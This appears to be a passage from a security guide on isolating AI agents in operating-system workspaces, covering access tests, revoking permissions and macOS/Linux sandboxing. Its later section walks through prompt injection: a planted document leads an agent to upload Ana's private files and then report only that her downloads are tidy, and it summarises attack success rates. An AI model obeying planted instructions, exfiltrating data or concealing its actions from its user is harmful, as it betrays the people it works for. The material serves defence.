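With the receipts read-only and the internet blocked, the self-employed person with 60 receipts may need no prompts. They can instead spend a few minutes comparing the spreadsheet with the receipts, starting with the largest amounts and checking that all 60 are there.

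## Testing, revoking and removing an agent's access

Before giving the agent the real receipts, the user can check its limits with a few dummy files. The test takes about ten minutes and needs only tools that come with Windows. It is worth repeating after a major Windows update or a change to the agent's permissions or connectors.

### A test with marker files

Suppose Ana is testing an agent in a workspace. She opens Command Prompt under her own account and creates three text files, each containing a made-up word:

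```
mkdir C:\Users\Ana\AgentTest
echo heron-4471 > C:\Users\Ana\AgentTest\private.txt
echo walnut-2086 > C:\Users\Public\Documents\public.txt
echo copper-9153 > C:\Users\Ana\Documents\granted.txt
```

The first file is in her profile but outside the six known folders, so the agent shouldn't have permission to open it. If OneDrive has moved her Documents folder, she needs to change the last path.

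The made-up words make it harder for the agent to wrongly report that it opened a file, because it can't know the word inside without reading the file, as long as Ana hasn't mentioned that word in the conversation.

Ana sets the agent's file access to "Ask every time". She then asks the agent to open Command Prompt in its workspace and run these commands. A developer can instead pass them to MXC one at a time.

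```
whoami /all
type C:\Users\Ana\AgentTest\private.txt
type C:\Users\Public\Documents\public.txt
type C:\Users\Ana\Documents\granted.txt
powershell -command Get-Clipboard
curl -I example.com
```

Two of the commands need some preparation:

- Microsoft doesn't explain whether a bare `type` command triggers the consent prompt for known folders. Ana should first ask the agent to open `granted.txt` in the usual way, and agree when Windows asks.
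- Just before the clipboard command, Ana copies a fourth word, such as "violet-3308", from Notepad. If she pastes the commands into the agent's app, she has to do that first, because copying them replaces whatever was on the clipboard.

She should also run the three `type` commands herself. If a file doesn't open for her, the path is wrong, and the agent's failure to open it doesn't show that its access is blocked. For the same reason, only "Access is denied" counts as a refusal, not a message that Windows can't find the file.

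The expected results below apply to an agent with its own account and session. They are based on Microsoft's description of agent accounts and its list of what a contained connector can reach.

| Check | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A name other than Ana's, without the Administrators group | Ana's name means the command ran under her account, so the other checks are testing the wrong thing. Membership of Administrators is a serious fault. |
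| `private.txt` | "Access is denied" | If "heron-4471" appears, the agent has Ana's access or somebody has shared the folder. |
| `public.txt` | "walnut-2086" | A refusal suggests that Windows now restricts agent accounts more tightly. Tasks that rely on public folders won't work. |
| `granted.txt` | "copper-9153" | A refusal means the permission didn't take effect. |
| Clipboard | Anything except "violet-3308", usually nothing | If "violet-3308" appears, the agent can read what Ana copies, including passwords. |
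| Internet | A short reply from the website | No reply means that a firewall or policy is blocking the connection, or that the PC is offline. |

Process isolation should give different results. The account name is Ana's, and attempts to open `public.txt` or connect to the internet should fail unless the policy allows them. If the policy makes a folder read-only, the developer should also try to change a marker file there. MXC's source code includes a test program, `wxc-ui-probe`, for the clipboard and other parts of the user interface. According to Holmwood, it runs inside a container and checks that operations fail when the policy forbids them.

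If MXC filters traffic through a proxy, a test showing that internet access is blocked needs a second check. In the June 2026 code, Holmwood found that the proxy filtered only programs that chose to use it, and others could connect directly. `curl` normally follows proxy settings, so it may be blocked when a malicious program wouldn't be. The command `curl --noproxy "*" -I example.com` tries to connect without the proxy. If it succeeds, the agent can still send data out. InfoQ (2026) considered the lack of working outbound filters in the June preview important because attackers who compromise an agent often use it to steal data.

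The commands also don't test the agent's connectors, which may run somewhere else. Ana can ask the agent to read `private.txt` through each connector that handles files. If the agent replies with "heron-4471", that connector probably runs in her own session, with her access.

A pass confirms that the settings work for ordinary requests such as `type`. The commands don't test whether an attacker could use a flaw in Windows to gain access without permission. The test also covers only the places where Ana put a marker file, so if she has a backup drive, it needs one too.

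The user should keep the output of `whoami /all` because it contains the agent's security identifier (SID). Once Windows has deleted the agent's account, its name no longer appears, and the SID helps the user find leftover permissions.

### Withdrawing access

Ana should stop the agent before changing its permissions. Windows checks access when a program opens a file, so a program that already has the file open can normally keep using it after she removes the permission.

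To withdraw one agent's access to personal files, she changes its "Files" setting to "Never allow". Microsoft doesn't say whether this also removes permissions that Windows has already added to the folders. Ana can check with this command, which lists the accounts that have access to Documents:

```
icacls C:\Users\Ana\Documents
```

If the agent's name or SID is still there, she can remove its entry under Properties > Security > Edit, or with a command like this one, which uses an invented SID:

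```
icacls C:\Users\Ana\Documents /remove:g *S-1-5-21-1111111111-2222222222-3333333333-1007
```

If `icacls` shows `(I)` beside the entry, the folder inherits it from a folder above it, and Ana has to remove it there. She should change the "Files" setting before removing the entry, or Windows might add it again the next time the agent requests access.

A file can also keep an entry after Ana moves it out of a shared folder. To search her whole profile for such entries, she can run `icacls C:\Users\Ana /findsid *<SID> /T /C`, replacing `<SID>` with the agent's SID. `/T` includes subfolders, and `/C` continues past errors.

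An administrator can turn the whole feature off with the "Experimental agentic features" switch in Settings. If Microsoft has moved the switch, Brink, in *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, gives the registry value behind it. The value is called `Enabled`, and 0 means off and 1 means on. This command shows the current value:

```
reg query HKLM\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Services\IsoEnvBroker /v Enabled
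```

The switch affects everyone on the PC, so it is excessive if only one agent is causing trouble. It won't stop an agent that runs as an ordinary program, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have said whether it stops MXC sessions.

To revoke an MXC agent's access to a folder, the developer removes the folder from the policy before the next run. Companies in the private preview that Nair describes can also use Intune to mark the folder as denied for a process container.

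Each method leaves something behind:

| Action | What it stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "Never allow" for one agent | New requests for the six known folders | Existing folder entries, access to public folders, the agent's copies |
| Remove the agent's entry from a folder | Access that depends on that entry | Access through a group such as Authenticated Users, the agent's copies |
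| Turn the feature off | New workspaces for everyone on the PC | Possibly agent accounts, their profiles and folder entries |
| Remove a folder from an MXC policy | Access on the next run, unless another permission allows it | Changes the agent has made, copies saved elsewhere |

Ana can confirm that the agent has lost access by asking it to open `granted.txt` again. If she has turned the feature off, the agent should be unable to start a workspace.

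The user also has to remember to withdraw access. Under Microsoft's principles, an agent's privileges should be "time bound", but none of the three file options has an expiry date. An agent that needed the Documents folder for one afternoon in March may still have access in December if she chose "Allow always".

### Copies in the agent's profile

Withdrawing access to Documents doesn't remove anything the agent has already copied. If the agent copied a bank statement to its own profile, it can still open that copy because its account owns the copy.

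An administrator can look for the agent's folder in `C:\Users` and check its Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders. It's best to do this before deleting anything, because the agent may have saved the only finished version of a spreadsheet there, or moved an original file there instead of copying it.

MXC deletes the agent's account at the end of a session's life cycle, but Holmwood's description of the code doesn't establish whether MXC also deletes the profile folder. In Windows generally, deleting an account can leave its profile folder behind. An administrator can remove an unwanted profile through "User Profiles" in Advanced system settings. This is better than deleting the folder in File Explorer, which leaves a record of the profile in the registry.

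Ana can't reach every copy. The agent may have uploaded a file, and an AI service may have stored text from it as part of the conversation. If the agent could read a password or access key, Ana should change it, since removing the file permission doesn't make it secret again.

### Permissions left after a crash

MXC's process isolation sometimes has to add entries to the permissions on the user's own files, and a crash can leave those entries behind. In the code Holmwood read, MXC therefore saves a small state file for each entry it adds. When the program in the container finishes, MXC uses these files to reverse the changes. It also tries to reverse them if the developer presses Ctrl+C or MXC hits an internal error. After a power cut, it can't reverse them until it next starts.

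A user who uninstalls the app after a crash may never start MXC again, so the permission entries could stay indefinitely. A later container with the same name would get the same SID and could use the old permission.

With session isolation, a leftover entry is less of a risk because the next agent account has a new SID. But Holmwood describes no similar recovery files for sessions, so entries for deleted accounts may build up on shared folders, where they appear as long SIDs without names. An administrator should compare these SIDs with the saved `whoami` output before removing them, because an unfamiliar SID could belong to something else.

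Some builds of MXC can instead use the Windows file broker, which avoids the problem because it does not change the files' permissions. MXC can clear a container's whole list of permitted paths with one command.

Windows Sandbox had a different clean-up fault in the June preview. MXC closed a sandbox by ending every program with a particular name on the PC, not just the one it had started. This could also have closed a sandbox that the user had opened for something else, and Windows Sandbox discards its contents when it closes.

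### Three known faults

Microsoft's support page lists three problems with the agent workspace, starting with Windows build 26220.7262. The page still listed them in June 2026, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have announced any fixes since.

An open Copilot Actions conversation can keep a PC from sleeping or trigger a warning that someone else is still using it. Closing any such conversations, or quitting Copilot, should fix both problems. Music or a video call can also keep a PC awake, and an administrator can run `powercfg /requests` to see which programs are responsible. The warning could also refer to a family member with an unsaved document, so it's worth checking the Users tab in Task Manager before shutting down.

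If Microsoft has ended Copilot Actions, as seems likely, people may no longer see either fault even if the underlying problem is still there.

The third affects companies that use Endpoint Privilege Management, an Intune feature that lets employees run approved programs with administrator rights. It can create extra profiles for agent accounts and leave them in `C:\Users` after the conversation ends. Their names typically end in `_$`. Microsoft said it was working on a fix but offered no workaround. Before deleting a leftover profile to free disk space, an administrator should check that no agent is running and that the profile contains nothing the employee needs.

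## What macOS, Linux and ChromeOS offer for separating an agent

Windows seems to be the only major desktop operating system that ships a separate account and session made for AI agents. As of December 2026, Apple doesn't appear to have announced an agent account, session or virtual display for the Mac. There is no sign of any of these in Ubuntu, Fedora or Red Hat's Linux either. Google has built a virtual display for agents into Android, but its guide to the feature doesn't mention laptops.

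Users of macOS, Linux and ChromeOS can build something similar to an isolated agent workspace from older features, mainly second accounts, per-app permissions and sandboxes. Some agent makers provide their own separation because the operating system offered none. Holmwood noted in June 2026 that OpenAI's Codex sandboxes itself with functions built into macOS and Linux, and that Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs in a local Linux virtual machine.

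### What Apple, Google and the Linux distributions ship

Apple wants apps to offer actions that its assistant Siri can call. *Platforms State of the Union* (2026) explains how developers declare these actions through a framework called App Intents. In a demonstration, Siri prepared a message in a sample app and asked "Ready to send it?" before sending it. An assistant that works this way doesn't need its own desktop. For computer-use agents from other companies, Apple has changed the Mac's permissions instead.

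Google's design is closer to the Windows workspace. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, an assistant requests a session for up to six apps, and Android asks the user for permission. Android then runs the apps on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots, taps, swipes and types. The user can take over, for example to confirm a payment. Only one session can run at a time, and only an assistant preinstalled by the manufacturer can start one.

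The apps on that display keep the user's existing data, which is convenient for tasks such as ordering tea through a café app that already has the customer's details. But a hijacked assistant could act as the user in every app the session covers, whereas a Windows agent account starts without the user's logins.

Google doesn't seem to have confirmed whether Computer Control works on its new Googlebook laptops, which were due to arrive on 4 October (Ingraham, 2026, *Google's pitch for Googlebooks*). The laptops run Googlebook OS (Li, 2026, *Googlebook OS review*). Daring Fireball's *The Talk Show* (2026) quotes a description of the system as built on Android 17, so the feature could be there.

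Google doesn't appear to offer an agent workspace in ChromeOS, its older laptop system, either. ChromeOS has an optional Linux environment in a virtual machine. A coding agent installed there can open only the personal folders the user shares with Linux in the Files app. This separates the agent more strongly than a second account would, but the agent can't operate ordinary ChromeOS apps.

The Linux companies have concentrated on containers for developers:

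- Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has a tool called Workshop that puts a development environment in a container without administrator rights over the PC. Canonical's *Introducing Workshop* explains that tools inside must request access to the user's desktop or login keys.
- Canonical also packages OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, which gives each agent its own sandbox, according to Canonical's *Securing AI agent workflows on Ubuntu with the new NVIDIA OpenShell snap*.
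- Red Hat lets developers run agents in an isolated environment on their own machines, so that they can observe them before moving them to a company's servers.
- Fedora is planning an AI Developer Desktop as a separate download. heise online's *Fedora plans AI Linux Desktop* reports that its initiators don't want to add AI functions to the existing editions. The plan covers tools for running AI models, with no mention of an account for agents.

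These containers suit coding agents. Workshop could show an app's window on the user's desktop, but that is different from giving an agent its own desktop, where it can use several apps and a person can watch.

### How macOS limits each app

macOS checks which app is requesting access as well as which account it runs under, whereas Windows normally checks only the account. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) describes the system that does this, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), which protects Desktop, Documents, Downloads and removable drives even from programs the user has started. TCC also covers command-line tools. A coding agent started from Terminal generally uses Terminal's permissions, so if the user has given Terminal access to everything, the agent has it too.

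Other permissions cover what an app can see and control. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) lists screen recording, monitoring of the keyboard and mouse, and Accessibility, which lets an app control the Mac. A computer-use agent needs Accessibility to click and type in other apps.

macOS 27, also called Golden Gate, protects more data from other apps. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains that it refuses by default to let an app open files in the private folders of another developer's apps, where earlier versions asked the user. The coverage is uneven, though. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager.

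Full Disk Access overrides many of these protections, and users often grant it to get past an error. Apple now regards it as a particular risk with agents. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Apple's warning that some developers were using it in ways that exposed emails, messages and browsing history without people fully understanding the risks.

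In macOS 27.2, one switch, "Device Control and Data Access", lets an app record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. The second test version of 27.3, released in November, splits it into Accessibility, for assistive tools, and "System & App Protection Override", for automation. The user can limit the override to particular apps, for example to Mail but not Messages (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). The user can also make an app ask each time. An app allowed to bypass the protections completely can see every window and record every keystroke, according to an Apple document quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci).

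Apple has similarly narrowed file access. The third beta of macOS 27.3, from December, adds Private Folders, which lets an app request specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). The prompt shows how many emails or messages the app could read (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*). A number like 48,000 emails may well make people think harder than the words "Full Disk Access", though nobody seems to have tested this.

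The new limits apply only to new requests. An agent that had Full Disk Access before the update keeps it unless the user turns that permission off, which makes the agent ask again. A new menu bar notice also appears when one app is controlling another. Pogorelec found testers complaining that they couldn't dismiss it, even for window managers they had approved long ago, and people may learn to ignore a notice that is always there.

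Viticci thinks the finer choices could lead more people to use agents from companies they don't fully trust. He also sympathises with a complaint that Apple's own Siri has comparable access without the same prompts. The agent still runs on the user's desktop and under the user's account, so separating it from them requires a second account.

### A second account on a Mac

On a Mac, an administrator can create a standard account for the agent in System Settings > Users & Groups. The agent then has its own home folder, settings and saved passwords. Each account that logs in gets its own desktop, so an agent with permission to record the screen doesn't capture the user's windows.

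macOS closes the user's Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures folders to other accounts. But folders that the user has created directly in the home folder, such as `~/projects`, are often readable by every account on the Mac. On Windows, the permissions on the profile normally protect such folders too. A developer can close one with `chmod 700 ~/projects`.

The user and the agent can exchange files through `/Users/Shared`, which all accounts can open. Watching the agent is harder because a Mac can keep several accounts logged in but its screen shows only one at a time, so the user has to switch accounts to see the agent's desktop. Programs keep running after the user switches away, but an agent that relies on screenshots and clicks may not work properly while its desktop is off the screen. Apple's Screen Sharing can show a second account's desktop in a window, but Apple designed it for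 connecting from another computer, so supervising the agent is easier with a second Mac.

Suppose Ana has 200 holiday photographs with names like `IMG_0417.jpg`, and wants an agent to name each one after its date and subject. On a Mac, she could do it like this:

1. She adds a standard account called `agent` and doesn't sign it in to her iCloud account, which would give the agent her synced files.
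2. She creates the folder `/Users/Shared/Lisbon` and copies the photographs into it. If they are in the Photos app, she exports them first, because the app keeps them in its own library.
3. She selects the folder, chooses File > Get Info, and adds `agent` with "Read & Write" under Sharing & Permissions. Without this step, the agent could look at the photographs but not rename them.
4. She switches to the agent's account and starts the agent. She asks it to write a script that renames the files, never overwrites one, and saves a list of old and new names.
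5. She switches back to her own account and carries on working. The shared folder is open in Finder, so she can see the names change.
6. She checks the list against some of the pictures and runs `ls /Users/Shared/Lisbon/*.jpg | wc -l`, which should print 200. A lower number could mean that two photographs of the same tram got the same name and one replaced the other.
7. She moves the photographs out of the shared folder, logs the agent out, and deletes its account and home folder in Users & Groups.

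The agent doesn't need permission to control other apps, because a script can rename files without clicking on anything. If the agent worked through Finder instead, it would need permission to record the screen and control Finder. In the 27.3 test version, Ana could limit that control to Finder.

On Windows, MXC can create and delete an agent's account for an app that has no administrator rights. On a Mac, Ana needs administrator rights to do this, and she has to remember to delete the account herself.

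### The sandbox built into macOS

A script that only renames files doesn't need an account of its own. macOS has a process sandbox, known as Seatbelt, that can restrict a program under the user's own account. MXC also uses it on Macs, where that support was still experimental in June. The user writes the rules in a text file called a profile:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny network*)
(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana"))
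(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/Shared/Lisbon") (literal "/dev/null"))
```

Later rules override earlier ones. The script can't use the network or read Ana's home folder, and it can change files only in the Lisbon folder. If she saves the profile as `photos.sb` and the agent's script as `rename.sh`, both in `/Users/Shared`, these commands run the script inside the sandbox:

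```
cd /Users/Shared
sandbox-exec -f photos.sb /bin/bash rename.sh
```

This profile protects against mistakes better than against malicious code. It starts by allowing everything, so a hostile script could try to get an app outside the sandbox to act for it. A stricter profile starts with `(deny default)` and lists everything the program needs, which takes much longer to get right. Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` years ago, which means it discourages using the command and might remove it.

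### A separate user and desktop on Linux

Linux separates accounts in much the same way. On current versions of Ubuntu and Fedora, other standard accounts normally can't open anything in a user's home folder, including folders like `~/projects`. PCs upgraded several times may still have looser permissions, which can be checked with `ls -ld /home/ana`.

Watching the agent work is easier on Linux than on a Mac. GNOME, the standard desktop on Ubuntu and Fedora, has a Remote Login feature that starts a desktop for an account without using the physical screen. People normally connect to it from another computer, but a remote desktop program on the same PC can also connect. The agent's desktop then appears in a window beside the user's own work, much as Microsoft intended for the Windows workspace.

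For the photographs, Ana first creates the account and a shared folder. On Ubuntu, the commands are:

```
sudo adduser agent
sudo install -d -o ana -m 755 /srv/lisbon
cp ~/Pictures/Lisbon/*.jpg /srv/lisbon/
setfacl -m u:agent:rwx /srv/lisbon
```

The last line adds an entry for the agent to the folder's access control list. Linux treats renaming a file as a change to the folder, so the agent can rename Ana's copies but not edit them. The same permission lets it delete the copies, so Ana keeps the originals in her Pictures folder.

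She then goes through these steps:

1. She turns on Remote Login under Settings > System > Remote Desktop and chooses a password for the connection. If the PC is on a shared network, she also blocks outside connections to it in the firewall.
2. She opens a remote desktop program, connects to `localhost`, which means her own PC, and logs in as `agent`.
3. She starts the agent in that window and gives it the same instructions as on the Mac.
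4. If the agent uses the screen, the desktop asks for permission to share it. Recent versions of GNOME use a display system called Wayland, which doesn't let one app freely capture or control another.
5. She watches in the window and can take the mouse there at any time. Afterwards she checks the list and counts the files.
6. She logs the agent out and removes its access before deleting the account:

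```
setfacl -x u:agent /srv/lisbon
sudo deluser --remove-home agent
```

The order matters because Linux identifies accounts by number and can reuse a deleted account's number for a new account. If Ana forgot the first command, the next account she created might be able to change the photographs. Windows avoids this by giving every account a new SID.

Setting this up takes more knowledge than early testers needed for the Windows workspace. The agent also has to support Linux and Wayland, and one designed to click anywhere without requesting permission may not work.

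### Narrower limits with namespaces and Landlock

Linux can also restrict a single program without a second account. A namespace gives a program its own view of part of the system, such as its files or network connections. Bubblewrap, a small tool that MXC also uses on Linux, can start the agent's script with almost nothing in view:

```
bwrap --unshare-all --clearenv --die-with-parent --new-session \
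  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --ro-bind rename.sh /rename.sh \
  --bind /srv/lisbon /photos --chdir /photos \
  /usr/bin/bash /rename.sh
```

The script can access the photographs in `/photos` and read-only copies of the system's tools, but not Ana's other files or the network. The agent needs to read the photographs before it writes the script, but it doesn't need permission to change them. Some Ubuntu releases restrict who can create namespaces, so `bwrap` may fail there until an administrator allows it.

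*Developing with AI on Ubuntu (2026)* warns that agents often inherit the user's environment variables, even inside a working sandbox. Bubblewrap's `--clearenv` option keeps those variables out. The article also notes that when a coding agent uses bubblewrap, the agent itself supplies the configuration. If Ana types the command herself, the agent can't widen its own limits. She can also use the same method with any agent, whereas Claude Code's sandbox doesn't protect someone who uses Cursor.

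Landlock, another part of the Linux kernel, lets a program limit which files it and anything it starts can open. The program doesn't need administrator rights to set these limits, and it can't lift them afterwards. A launcher can therefore restrict itself to the Lisbon folder and then start the agent, which inherits the restriction. Other folders remain in place, but the agent can't open the files in them.

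InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* describes Guardian Shell, a project that combines Landlock with other kernel controls to give each agent its own policy without changing the agent's code. A tool like this would be easier for most people than writing rules by hand, but they would have to find and install it themselves.

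## What an attacker can do without leaving the workspace

A permission limits which files an agent can open, but not what the agent does with them afterwards. An attacker can therefore steal files from someone who has set up an agent workspace correctly, without finding a flaw in Windows or escaping from the agent's account. The attack needs three conditions:

1. The agent reads something that the attacker wrote.
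2. The agent can open private files.
3. The agent can send data to a place where the attacker can collect it.

The first condition is the easiest to meet. As *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, an attacker only needs to place text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a document. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's PC or to the conversation with the agent.

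Computer-use agents have an extra difficulty because they work from screenshots. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) note in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that a screenshot mixes an app's own buttons with text from strangers, without marking which is which. A click may land on the app's toolbar or on a button that the attacker controls.

The second condition holds once the user agrees to share the known folders. The third holds whenever the agent has an internet connection, because an agent that can open a web page can usually also fill in a form or upload a file.

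### One bad document in Downloads

Suppose Ana asks an agent in a workspace to sort her Downloads folder. She has given it access to the six known folders, and it can use the internet. One of her downloads is a coffee machine manual, and somebody has added instructions to it that a person reading the page can't see.

1. The agent opens the manual to find out what it is, and takes the hidden text as part of its task.
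2. It searches Documents and Pictures for tax returns, bank statements and passport scans.
3. It uploads them to a website.
4. It finishes sorting the folder and tells Ana that her downloads are tidy.

Windows allows all of this because the agent's account has permission to open the files and the browser in its session can connect to websites. If Ana has turned on auditing, the log shows the agent's account opening files she allowed it to open.

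The separate account still makes a large difference to what the attacker gets:

| What the attacker wants | Result |
|---|---|
| Tax returns, scans and photos in the six folders | Lost: the agent can copy, change or delete them |
| A list of passwords saved as an ordinary document | Lost if it is in one of the six folders |
| Files in public folders or on an open second drive | Probably lost |
| Passwords and logins stored in Ana's browser | Protected by the separate account |
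| Login keys and app data elsewhere in her profile | Protected by the separate account |
| Her clipboard and open windows | Protected by the separate session |
| Control of the whole PC | Protected, unless the attacker also has a flaw to exploit |

Ana's browser logins are safe, but the theft of her documents may still do serious harm. A passport scan or tax return shows her date of birth and address, which she can't change as easily as a stolen password.

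The workspace also limits malware less than the table might suggest. If the hijacked agent downloads and runs a malicious program, the program has only the agent's rights. But Desktop is one of the six folders, so the agent can leave a malicious file there or replace a shortcut that Ana uses every day. If she opens either one, the malicious program starts under her account. Antivirus software or a Windows warning may stop it, but the separation between accounts won't, because Ana started the program herself.

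Removing any one of the three conditions changes the result:

| Condition removed | Theft | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text | No planted instructions to cause it | Only the agent's own mistakes |
| Access to private files | Only the files the task needs | Only the files the task needs |
| A way to send data out | Mostly blocked | Still possible |

Ana can't easily remove the first condition here, because a Downloads folder contains mostly other people's files. Removing it is more practical for a task such as renaming photographs she took herself, as long as the agent doesn't also browse the web.

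Removing access to private files works well. If the agent can open only a folder of copies, as in the earlier example with 60 receipts, an attacker using hidden instructions can reach only those copies. The attacker could still misuse the agent's internet connection, to send spam, for instance.

Blocking the agent's internet access prevents the upload but not sabotage. The agent could still delete the contracts, or change the account number on an invoice that Ana is about to pay. Some data could also leave through OneDrive. If Ana shares part of her Documents folder through it, a file that the agent saves there reaches the people she shares with, because OneDrive runs under her account and uses her connection.

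### Microsoft's warning and the reaction to it

Microsoft warned of the same danger in November 2025, saying that agents could be tricked into stealing data or installing malware. Its support page originally advised people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. Windows also required users to accept a warning before they could turn the feature on.

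Technology sites were critical. It's FOSS's *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware* objected that Microsoft was shipping a feature that attackers could trick into installing malware. It listed Microsoft's safeguards but noted that an AI system prone to unexpected behaviour would still have access to personal files. Privacy Guides' *Windows Announces “Experimental Agentic Features,” Admits Potential for Prompt Injection and Malware* (2025) put Microsoft's admission in its headline. In Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's new agentic AI features introduce new security risks introduced by AI*, Jowi Morales saw "several red flags" despite the limits, but was glad the feature was off by default.

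Abhijith M B of Windows Latest asked why Windows should be the test bed for agents that Microsoft considered risky enough to need separate accounts, isolated sessions and tamper-evident logs. He thought the design seemed smart in theory, but that one serious exploit could undo much of the trust Microsoft was trying to rebuild after Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots. Microsoft had delayed and reworked Recall after a similar backlash.

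The need for isolation is by itself a weak argument against a feature. Browsers isolate web pages because some are hostile, and people are better off with browsers than without them. The complaint about personal files is stronger, because the first preview's single switch also gave agents access to the folders where most people keep what a thief would want.

Another objection to the warning is that it shifts responsibility to users while giving them very little information for judging the risk. Ana can't see hidden text in a PDF, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have published how often attacks using such text succeed against Copilot Actions. An administrator can also accept the risk for family members who never saw the warning.

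On the same support page, Microsoft defends going ahead by arguing that agents are open to attack like any other software, so Windows must be able to contain them. It describes the preview as a way to gather feedback from a limited group, with more detailed controls to follow before general release. This is a reasonable answer to the question about the test bed. In December, Microsoft partly kept its promise of more detailed controls by adding separate consent for each agent.

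The support page now recommends that people read the information and understand the implications, whereas it used to tell them to enable the feature only if they did. This gentler wording only weakly answers the objection about responsibility, because the user still has to make the same judgement.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Planted instructions are rare on the open web. Seip and colleagues cite a 2026 crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one for every 78,000 addresses. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every two years. But an attacker can email someone a document containing instructions instead of waiting for an agent to find them, so it matters how often agents obey the planted instructions they read.

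No published test seems to have measured this for an agent in the Windows workspace. Most tests of agents that use a graphical interface take place on the web, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which names OS-Harm, with 150 tasks, as the main test for desktop systems. The closest results for Windows therefore come from other computer-use and browser agents:

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
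|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Computer use, public competition | 16.2% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Computer use, public competition | 1.1% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Computer use, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
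| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Browser, no added safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser, no added safeguards | 3.7% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking. For example, they don't show that Opus 4.6 was 16 times as easy to fool as Opus 4.5.

The first two rows come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In the eight computer-use scenarios, the agent worked on simple web pages, such as a booking system, and the attacker could put text in a sidebar or an advertisement. Across all models that could take part, 3.13% of computer-use attempts succeeded.

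In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and then hid it from the user. In one, an assistant was checking email for urgent messages. A fake marketing email made it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which would have looked ordinary and helpful to the user.

The attackers had advantages over real ones, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But the rates also include thousands of clumsy attempts by beginners, and a real attacker would send only the best version.

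Such an attacker can test attacks on their own PC, using the same model as the victim, until one works. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A low success rate per attempt is therefore limited reassurance if the attacker can send one effective document to thousands of people.

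Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed, according to the Opus 4.6 results in Anthropic's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a new model), as reported by VentureBeat. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that result did not predict how it would behave with a screen and a mouse.

An earlier test by the security firm Gray Swan shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured 63% suggests that some situations are much harder to exploit than others, so an attacker who fails repeatedly may do better by switching targets than by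 rewording the attack.

Attackers can also study their failed attempts and adjust their approach. *SIR* (2026) tested an automated attacker that did this against three computer-use agents. The attacker succeeded more often than the benchmark's fixed attacks, so a good score on a fixed test may overstate an agent's safety.

The benchmark, *RedTeamCUA* (2025), combines websites with desktop apps and counts separately how often an agent attempts the attacker's goal and how often it succeeds. The difference matters for older results, because a less capable agent may follow the planted text and then fail to find the right button. A more capable agent that followed planted text just as often would do more harm.

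**Newer models.** Resistance to prompt injection has improved greatly in 2026, though unevenly. A second-hand summary of Anthropic's April system card, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, reports that single attempts against computer-use agents succeeded about 0.4% of the time with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 12% to 14% with Sonnet 4.6. In July, Anthropic reported the browser results in the table, along with attack success rates of 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5. These July tests used no safeguards, and the models reasoned before they acted. Mythos is Anthropic's most powerful series, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool.

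Opus 5 did better still with Anthropic's own software around it. Attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With a sample of that size, the true rate at which attacks succeed could still be 1% or 2%. In Gray Swan's more general test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. According to the same article, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

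The July figures are recent, but Anthropic has since released stronger models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card, reports another improvement against injection, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists injection among the topics in the November card. The competition's results for other companies are a generation older. Anyone choosing an agent should find out which model it uses and look for that model's computer-use results, since browser scores leave out the desktop apps and local files that a workspace makes available.

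### Partial remedies

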